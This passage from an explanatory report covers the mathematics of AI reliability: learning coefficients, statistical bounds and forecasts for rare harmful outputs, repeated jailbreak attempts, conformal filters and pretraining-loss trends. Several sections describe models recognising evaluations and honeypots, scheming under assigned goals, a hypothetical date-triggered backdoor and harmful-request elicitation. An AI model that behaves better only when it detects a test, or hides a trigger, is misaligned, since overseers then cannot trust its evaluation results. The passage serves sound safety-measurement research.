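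In a large network, nobody knows how far inputs can push along each of thousands of directions, or which combinations are possible. A crude bound, which assumes that every layer amplifies a disturbance as much as it can, would be useless if each of 32 layers could double it, because a disturbance of 0.001 might then grow to about four million. To prove that the scales are separated, one would have to show that later layers damp such disturbances, as the chain of spins does at K = 1, including for inputs nobody has tried.

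In a discussion of *Renormalization Redux*, one of its writers suggests treating networks the way physicists treat impure metals. Close to an impurity, physicists describe that impurity exactly and average only over the ones further away. For a network, this would mean keeping the few circuits that matter for a particular behaviour and renormalising the rest. This would accurately describe the example above once somebody had done the hard part, which is finding y.

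### Counting the weights that fit

Singular learning theory instead reduces a trained network mainly to its loss and its learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity. λ depends on the volume of weight settings that perform nearly as well.

Take two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss above its minimum be a² + b². The best setting is a single point at the bottom of a bowl. The fraction of settings whose excess loss is at most ε is πε/4. Now let the excess loss be a²b² instead. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The corresponding fraction is

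√ε (1 + ln(1/√ε)).

For ε = 0.0001, the fraction of all settings is 0.008 percent for the bowl and 5.6 percent for the cross, about 700 times as much. In general, the fraction shrinks as ε^λ times a power of a logarithm, with λ equal to 1 for the bowl and ½ for the cross. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, one of the theory's leading proponents, calls the underlying property degeneracy, meaning that different weights can produce the same model.

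Watanabe's theorem turns this geometry into a prediction about learning. Let F be the free energy, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to n examples when averaged over all weights. As n grows,

F = nS + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder.

Here S is the average surprise of the examples under the true distribution, and m depends on the power of the logarithm (m is 1 for the bowl and 2 for the cross). The remainder stays bounded in probability. For an ordinary model with d weights, λ is d/2, and degeneracy can only lower it. *Math for AI safety* adds that the expected excess loss on new examples is approximately λ/n. With a λ of 1,000 and a million examples, that is about 0.001.

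Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for simple cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for networks without nonlinear steps, and for many slightly richer ones there are only upper bounds. For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version of λ, which describes the surroundings of the weights that training reached. They start from those weights and run gradient descent with added noise, which makes the weights wander among nearby settings. If the noise has the right strength, then

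λ ≈ n × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start) / ln n.

If the loss rises by 0.0005 on average and n is a million, λ is about 36. The solution is then about as complex as an ordinary model with 72 weights, however many weights the network has.

*Math for AI safety* reports that the estimate jumps at certain points in training, when the network seems to acquire new internal structure. Researchers have seen this mostly in fairly small networks, but they have also used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. *Patterning* (2026) uses the local coefficient as one coordinate of a network's structure. It links such coordinates to the training data through susceptibilities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to a small change in another.

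The rare phrase barely affects λ, just as it barely affects the average loss. Suppose changing the weight on y from −30 to 0 would raise the training loss by 5 on the one input in a million that contains the phrase. Over 100,000 examples, the total loss would rise by 0.5 on average, too little for Bayesian learning to distinguish clearly between the two settings. With that amount of data, the weight counts as almost free in the theory, even though it determines whether an attack succeeds.

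### Do real networks reach the limit?

The theorem holds in the limit as n goes to infinity, and convergence can be very slow. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) warns that the quantity researchers estimate from finite data is not the theorem's λ, and that in one toy model the difference shrinks only logarithmically. For the cross, the usual estimate with a million examples and no sampling error is 0.42 instead of 0.5. Halving that error would take about a trillion examples.

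In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Greenspan's co-authors, argues that realistic networks are usually nowhere near the limit. He accepts that training resembles Bayesian learning and that the theorem is correct. But the theorem assumes that the number of weights stays fixed while the amount of data grows indefinitely. For a network with very many weights, the amount of data needed to guarantee the theorem's accuracy could, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of weights.

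Vaintrob's other main complaint is that the degeneracy has to be exact. We can see why by adding a tiny bowl to the cross:

a²b² + 0.000001 (a² + b²).

The only best setting now has both weights at zero, and λ is 1 in the limit, as for any bowl. But the extra term makes no noticeable difference until there are about a million examples, and the estimate gets close to 1 only at around a trillion. With any smaller dataset, the cross describes learning better than the exact limit does. One could treat the cross as an effective theory with a range of validity, much as mgh works near the ground. This requires the large term to be much larger than the small one.

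Vaintrob gives an example without such a gap. A two-layer network with no nonlinear step learns to reproduce a matrix as a product of two others. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. If many of them were exactly zero and the others were large, singular learning theory would describe the process well. In real networks, however, most singular values fall off roughly as i^(−α), where i is the value's position in the list from largest to smallest and α is between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth is 6.3 percent of the first and the two-thousandth is 4.8 percent, so there is no natural cutoff for treating them as zero. Vaintrob reports that singular learning theory then predicts even the wrong power law for how the free energy depends on the amount of data.

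A second example is networks that learn addition with a fixed modulus, as on a clock face. A theory for networks with many units predicts, and experiments confirm, that each unit's weights behave like a random draw from a common distribution. To first order, the free energy depends on that distribution and not on any degenerate point. Singular learning theory requires the free energy's leading coefficient to be a rational number, but in this case it isn't.

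Vaintrob still thinks highly of the experiments done under the theory's name. In one, he and Nina Panickssery found that the estimated coefficient tracks the length of description the learned algorithm needs, both in networks that had memorised the sums and in those that had learned the general rule. Vaintrob argues that such measurements would be just as meaningful if the theorem did not apply, because they rest on general links between thermodynamics and learning. He also hopes that degenerate points will turn out to matter after all, in a smaller set of variables that renormalisation might reveal.

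The theory's defenders have several responses. Watanabe extended the theory to data that a model cannot reproduce exactly, so a perfect fit is not essential. Ordinary training may also be closer to Bayesian learning than it looks, since *Math for AI safety* cites work by Khan and Rue that derives gradient descent with small batches as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. The trade-off between loss and complexity also seems to occur in practice. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that small transformers trained on regression problems first learned a simple general method and later switched to a more complex one with a lower loss, as one would expect from the formula.

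Defenders concede that they can't yet say what distinguishes neural networks from other degenerate models. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) makes a broader case for the work by comparing AI with early steam engines, which engineers couldn't make safe without a science.

These replies are good reasons to keep measuring the coefficient, but they don't resolve the problem in the matrix example, which is the lack of a gap, because allowing an imperfect fit does not create one. Researchers can check a particular network by repeating the estimate with different amounts of data and different noise strengths, much as McKeon's team refitted its pipe law to different stretches of the measurements. If the theorem's leading term describes the network, the estimates should level off at a common value. Vaintrob says that in the cases of interest they do not, even approximately.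 A developer can still compare the coefficients of two networks if they are estimated in the same way, but can't put either one into Watanabe's formula and rely on the remainder being small.

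## Bounding how often a rare failure will happen

Nobody can yet prove a limit on how often a chatbot will fail from its internal structure, so developers have to get one from its outputs. Counting failures in tests gives a statistical bound, but a useful bound on very rare failures requires either an enormous number of tests or extra assumptions.

### What testing alone can show

The calculation that gave 299 metal specimens works for any failure rate. If a chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failure in n independently drawn ones is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent limit

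p = −ln 0.05 / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n.

A single failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

After a million clean conversations, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in a million. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have 3,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to three failures a day would take a billion clean conversations.

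Engineers ran into this problem long ago with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single computer and 114 years with 10,000.

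They also asked whether an empirical law could help, since programs get more reliable as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that line continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

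Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. In one system they examined, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold, because testing finds the frequent faults first. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so programmers have to test again for a long time after each fix. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

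AI developers can speed up testing by running many copies of a model at once. At 1,000 conversations per second, three billion would take 35 days. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to decide whether each output is correct. If a person needed one minute per conversation, checking three billion would take about 5,700 years without a break. Another model can do the checking, but then the bound covers only failures that the checker recognises. If the checker misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles, and if it misses every failure of a certain kind, the test gives no bound on how often that kind happens.

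### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures treats all conversations without a failure alike, although some came much closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this difference with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful query 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, a single test will almost certainly show a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 0.001.

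What matters most for a large deployment is how high the highest of these probabilities gets. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest of many random draws, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting the share equal to 1/n and solving for the probability gives

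−ln Q(n) = c / n^γ,

where c and γ come from the fitted line. The left side is the surprise of the unwanted behaviour on the one-in-n query, so the formula looks like a scaling law for loss with the number of queries in place of compute.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the law it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten:

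| One query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | forecast |

Even when the model almost never fails in a test, we can use the results to forecast that a million queries would probably include one that makes it fail about once in 15 attempts. But the forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest measured failure rates. If the second measured value were 0.005 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query would drop from 6.5 to 2.6 percent.

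To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four versions of Anthropic's Claude were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They fitted the law to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more, although most of the probabilities were very small. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 230 on average. It also gave an underestimate, the more dangerous kind of error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method.

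A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In some cases, no query in the evaluation set produced the keyword more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75 percent of those cases.

A forecast for the worst query can also make a deployment look safer than it is, because small risks add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.01 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, the deployment will produce about ten harmful answers, even though each query is very unlikely to produce one. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

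All these tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on a dataset of real user prompts labelled as toxic, forecasting the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

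They also worked out why the forecast can be too high or too low, so a developer can't assume the method is cautious. When the tail is a straight line, the usual way of ranking the top scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster further into the tail, or if the evaluation lacks a rare kind of query. In one experiment, they made 0.32 percent of the prompts strong attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these, and the line then describes only the weaker prompts. Fitting a better curve to such a sample would not help, because the 44 prompts may carry no information about the missing kind.

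Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until its worst scores can be predicted accurately from a small sample. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. However, a predictable model isn't necessarily safe. In an early version of the training, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password on new prompts rose from 11 percent to more than 50 percent. They fixed this by blocking the part of each update that would raise a risk score, and the highest chance of a leak then fell sharply. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

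An extreme-value forecast is therefore more informative than a count of zero, but nobody has proved a limit on the error of the extrapolated line. The 3/n rule, by contrast, has a proven confidence level.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−kp) when p is small. The arithmetic is the same as for testing, so an attacker who makes 3/p attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For example, a request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will probably succeed within 30,000 attempts.

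For a single request, then, the chance of total failure falls exponentially with k. But when researchers averaged over many requests, they found that the share still unanswered fell much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the way p varies between requests. Suppose that near zero the density of p is C p^(b−1), where C and b are constants. The average share still unanswered after many attempts is then about

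∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) / k^b,

as one can check by substituting u = kp. Here Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. The reason is that after k attempts, the attacker has succeeded with nearly all requests whose p is well above 1/k and with few of those whose p is well below it. The share that remains is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k, which shrinks as 1/k^b.

The following table compares two sets of requests with the same average success rate of 1 percent per attempt. In one set, every request has a p of 1 percent. In the other, p is spread evenly between 0 and 2 percent, so b is 1.

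| Attempts per request | Still unanswered, all at 1% | Still unanswered, spread from 0 to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.5% |

After ten attempts the two sets look almost the same, but after a thousand they differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Someone who measured only the average success rate could not tell which column to expect.

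Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a density of this form gives a power law in k and that, under mild conditions, a power law in k implies a density of this form. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, each of which separately followed the exponential curve. The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose average fell faster than any power law. That model had no requests with a tiny p, and it complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts.

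The theory also gives a better way to forecast the exponent. One fits a distribution to the individual success rates, including the number of requests for which no attempt succeeded, and calculates the curve from that distribution instead of drawing a line through the averages. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of the usual fit.

A developer could use such a curve to decide how many attempts to allow per user. But the curve assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts. The curve also depends on which requests are in the collection, not just on the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, similarly point out that the law Jones and colleagues found may describe the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour in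 a given situation.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for a failure with probability 10^(−10), just as it does for one with probability 10^(−20). In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to tell such cases apart. They studied small transformers with one to four layers and tried to estimate how often a chosen token would be the model's most likely next token, given random inputs from distributions they could write down exactly.

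The method that did best was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the failure common and then corrects for the change. Each failure counts with the weight

probability of the input under the original distribution / probability under the new one.

Suppose a failure occurs only when a certain token comes first, which happens once in a billion inputs. If the researcher puts that token first in half the inputs, about 500 of 1,000 samples will fail. Each failing sample has a weight of 10^(−9)/0.5, or 2 × 10^(−9), so the average over all 1,000 samples is about 10^(−9), the true failure rate. With ordinary sampling, the researcher would need about a billion inputs to see one failure.

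However, the researcher has to know which inputs are likely to cause the failure. If a second token also causes failures but the new distribution almost never includes it, the estimate will nearly always be too low, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search for suitable inputs often finds none, so the estimate is zero. The paper instead approaches the failure in stages and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. Nine stages with a 10 percent chance each give a probability of 10^(−9), and a researcher can measure each 10 percent chance with a modest number of samples.

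Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect its answers and reweight them to match the original model. According to Pernice and Aranguri, this takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their own method blends the next-token scores of a model with those of a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. As the blend moves towards the original model, the logarithm of its rate of compliance with a harmful request falls roughly along a straight line. They extend this line to estimate the original model's rate.

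Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times out of 100. The method identified which of these the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its probabilities are accurate. They also warn that the straight line is an observation that may not hold in other settings.

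In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that such small probabilities matter mainly because they can grow when conditions change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No test with ordinary dates would catch this, and a search based on outputs would have to find the right date by chance. Hilton therefore sees more promise in methods that examine a model's internals, and Greenspan and colleagues also hope to find a worst-case bound that way.

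### Conformal prediction

Two other approaches rest on theorems. One is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed around 2000. It can add a guarantee to almost any system without assumptions about how that system works.

Suppose a filter gives each conversation a danger score, and a developer wants it to catch at least 99 percent of dangerous conversations. The developer collects 999 dangerous conversations that played no part in building the filter, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The filter then blocks every conversation that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. The guarantee is

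P(the filter misses the next dangerous conversation) ≤ 10/1,000 = 1 percent.

The proof uses the same argument about ranks that gave 19 as the number of earlier forecasts for a 95 percent interval. If the old conversations and the new one are exchangeable, the new score has a 1 percent chance of being among the ten lowest of the 1,000, and the filter would miss the new conversation only in that case. The guarantee holds even for a bad filter, but the threshold then has to be so low that the filter also blocks many harmless conversations.

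The guarantee averages over possible sets of 999 conversations. For the set that the developer collected, the true miss rate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 percent. The guarantee also averages over kinds of conversation. If 1 percent of dangerous conversations are in a language that the filter can't read, the filter could miss every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The developer can repeat the procedure separately for each language if there are enough examples in each.

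Like testing, the method needs many examples to bound a rare failure. With n dangerous conversations, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without blocking everything is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million takes 999,999 of them. These may be harder to find than a million ordinary conversations.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The 3/n rule and conformal prediction need cases that were not used in training. Another family of theorems uses only the training data. Training selected the network's weights because they did well on those data, so a low error on them is expected. The theorems account for this by adding a penalty to the training error when they bound the error on new cases.

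Suppose someone fixes a code for describing networks before seeing the data, and the trained network takes C bits in that code. The 5 percent allowance for being wrong now has to cover every network that training might have picked, and a network with a C-bit description gets a share of 2^(−C). Repeating the first calculation of this section with 0.05 × 2^(−C) in place of 0.05 gives, for a network that makes no errors on n independent training examples,

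error rate ≤ (C ln 2 + 3) / n.

If the network was fixed in advance, C is zero and this is the 3/n rule again. For a network that does make training errors, a similar argument gives

error rate ≤ training error rate + √((C ln 2 + 3) / 2n).

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the average error of networks drawn from a probability distribution over weights, rather than the error of a single network. They replace the C ln 2 term with a measure of how far training has moved this distribution from one chosen beforehand.

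For a long time these bounds were useless for large networks. Storing 125 million weights at 16 bits each takes 2 billion bits. With 10 million training documents, the square root in the bound comes to about 8.3, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues trained a model of about this size in a highly compressible form and got the first such bound better than guessing for a language model. It limited the average loss to about 8.4, compared with 10.8 for a model that gives all tokens equal probability. Ordinary models of that size reach a loss of about 3.

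A year later they counted individual tokens instead of documents, which gives far more examples, and got meaningful bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters. In a rough calculation, a model of that size at 4 bits per weight takes 280 billion bits, and with 2 trillion training tokens the square root in the bound is 0.22. The model's error rate in predicting tokens could then be at most 22 percentage points higher than in training. But tokens within a document are not independent, and the version of the theorem that allows for this covers only fresh next tokens after the same training texts, not entirely new documents.

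Compression bounds help explain why networks with billions of weights do not simply memorise their data. They are of little use for rare failures, because they are far looser than the bounds developers can get by testing the finished model. Even if the 70-billion-parameter model had made no errors in training, it would take about 6 × 10^16 training examples for a compression bound to put a limit of 3 in a million on its error rate. A million tests on fresh data with no errors would give the same limit.

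### When later cases differ from the tests

Strigini, who wrote one of the 1993 papers, observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses claiming accidents are extremely improbable are "so often wrong". With AI systems, the assumption most likely to fail is that later cases will resemble the tested ones.

The simplest way for the bound to fail is for people to start using the system differently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers had no measure of how demanding an environment is that would let them convert one site's figure into the other's. Even a small change in use can invalidate a tight bound. Suppose a million clean tests bound the failure rate at 3 in a million, and then one conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the tests did not include.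 If the model fails in all of those, the failure rate rises to about 1,000 in a million. A service with a billion conversations a day would then have about a million failures a day, when the bound had predicted at most 3,000.

Extrapolations are at least as fragile. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sources of prompts that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can still differ by any amount in their worst cases. When they fitted the forecast to the mildest kind of attack and deployed the model against the other kinds, the forecast's squared error rose more than fourfold.

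If developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the test cases that will become more common. This works for failure rates and conformal prediction, but it can't account for kinds of cases that never appeared in the tests.

Attackers who search for failures break the assumption. When someone tries a prompt, studies the refusal and improves the prompt, the resulting cases are not interchangeable with those in a random test set. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their claims about misuse to attackers who do not adapt.

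Developers can partly solve this problem by sampling attackers instead of prompts. If a developer hires 30 teams, gives each a week to break the system and none succeeds, the calculation for tests without failures gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 10 percent of such teams would succeed. This bound accounts for teams that adapt their attacks, but it is loose and covers only attackers like the hired ones. If successful attackers publish their methods, even attackers who resemble the hired teams will soon succeed more often.

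The model can also tell tests from real use. More realistic tests can reduce this problem, but models are getting better at spotting tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, published in November 2026 by the AI evaluation group METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability evaluations, which test what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task was recognisably a honeypot, a trap that offers the model a chance to misbehave.

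A model that can tell when someone is checking its conduct could behave better during the check, although telling two kinds of test apart is not quite the same as telling a test from real use. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that placed honeypots in real codebases, found that models which recognised the test were usually less likely to scheme, meaning to pursue a conflicting goal in secret, with notable exceptions in which they schemed anyway. The researchers had given the models these conflicting goals, so the study does not measure how often ordinary models scheme.

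Anthropic found a similar effect when it suppressed a model's internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, according to one of its system cards (the reports that accompany new models), quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and random changes of the same sort had much smaller effects. Even with the signal suppressed, the rate stayed below that of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the model's ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable.

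A simple calculation shows how recognition weakens a bound. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those, while in the remaining tests it fails at the same rate as in real use. Only the n(1 − r) unrecognised tests provide evidence, so the limit on the real failure rate is

3 / (n(1 − r)).

If the model recognises 90 percent of a million tests, the limit rises from 3 to 30 in a million. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no limit, however large n is. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. If the most dangerous situations are also the hardest to fake, the tests it fails to recognise will mostly be mild ones.

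Developers can avoid much of this problem for chatbots by replaying recorded conversations with real users, since the model sees exactly the same text and so has no sign that it is being tested. Replaying is harder with agents, which act on files, websites and other people's systems. Once an agent does something the original agent didn't, the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and the developer has to invent it.

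## Noticing that a law has stopped holding

Forecasts and statistical bounds hold only while later cases resemble earlier ones, and people may not notice when that changes. Often the first sign is that measurements start to deviate from a fitted law. But measurements also deviate by chance, and anyone who looks at enough graphs will find bends in some of them. To tell whether the law has failed or the deviation is noise, one has to compare the law with rival curves and know exactly what it was supposed to describe.

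### Laws over scale and trends over time

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer trains larger models by one recipe, whereas a trend over time describes the models that developers released as their data, designs and budgets changed. The two can look alike on a graph, but different events cause them to stop holding.

Suppose that under a fixed recipe the loss follows L = E + A / C^α, where C is compute and E is the floor. If compute grows over the years, the loss falls at the rate

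α × (growth rate of ln C) × (L − E).

If α is 0.05 and compute grows fourfold a year, a loss that starts 0.50 above the floor falls by 0.033 in the first year, 0.031 in the second and 0.029 in the third. The drops get smaller as the gap to the floor shrinks, so the curve should flatten even when compute grows steadily.

If the trend over time gets steeper instead, compute may have started to grow faster, or the developer may have found a better recipe. Neither refutes the scaling law, which fails only if models trained by the same recipe deviate from its predictions as they get larger. A trend over time may also continue smoothly after a scaling law has failed, because engineers changed the recipe in response. A developer can tell these cases apart by training models of several sizes with an old, unchanged recipe, but outsiders can't because they see only the released models.

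### Comparing curves on unseen data

A line with a bend has more adjustable constants than a straight one, so it always fits the existing points at least as well. A common way to correct for this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours the curve with the lowest value of

n ln(S/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of points, S the sum of the squared errors and k the number of constants. A bend adds two constants, its date and the second slope. With 13 points this costs 2 ln 13, or 5.1, so the bend has to reduce the squared errors by about a third to be worth including. Even that is lenient, because the program picks the best date out of many. If ten possible dates each had a 5 percent chance of showing a false break, and the ten were independent, at least one would do so 40 percent of the time. (Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower.)

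A harder test is to predict data that were not used in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this test to compare eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It covers four measures: Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the length of software tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all the later data, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the six months after the fitted data. They also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve ranked first.

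Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could establish a speed-up but not a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. Developers had not trained models for that test's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, but the test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The speed-up is therefore well supported in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, but uncertain elsewhere.

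The split between reasoning and other models is more convincing than a date found by searching, because it corresponds to a known change in how developers trained models. But a trend in the best model available at each date can also combine changes in different developers' progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), examined the companies separately and found that the industry's break in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Someone who saw only the combined trend might conclude that the speed of progress had doubled twice, although each company had sped up only once.

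### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining, on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

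Scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so something other than steady growth in compute under one recipe must explain the bend. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the bend is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the amount of test code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. The change of tokenizer that came with GPT-4o, mentioned earlier, could also have distorted the measurement if OpenAI did not correct for it.

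Changing the tokenizer can change the loss because loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.90 becomes 0.95. That rise would cancel out two years of progress at the early rate and make the first segment look flatter than it was. The new tokenizer could not have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer or the test changed again. Reporting loss per character would avoid this problem.

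Faster growth in compute is a second candidate, but its plausibility depends on how fast compute was growing before. By the formula for the rate of fall, compute alone can make the loss fall seven times as fast only if ln C grows seven times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing about 16,000-fold a year (4^7), which is absurd. If it had been growing 1.3-fold a year, about sixfold (1.3^7) would be enough. OpenAI's graph does not show compute, so outsiders can't tell which case applies. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

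The third possibility is a better recipe, and the dispute is over whether the improvements will continue at this pace. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticises METR's report for leaving out "the null hypothesis to beat". Under that hypothesis, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true.

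The sizes of the two falls are compatible with it. At METR's rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years to February 2026, and by about 0.12 over the next nine months. A steady fall of about 0.05 a year would have reached the same point. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, so the first part of the steeper fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached.

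If the fall came from a backlog, it should slow once the backlog is used up. Over one more year, the loss would drop by about 0.05 if the decline returned to its long-run average rate, and by 0.16 if the steep trend continued. A few more models, with their compute and actual training dates, should be enough to tell which of these is happening. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company may hold back a finished model for months.

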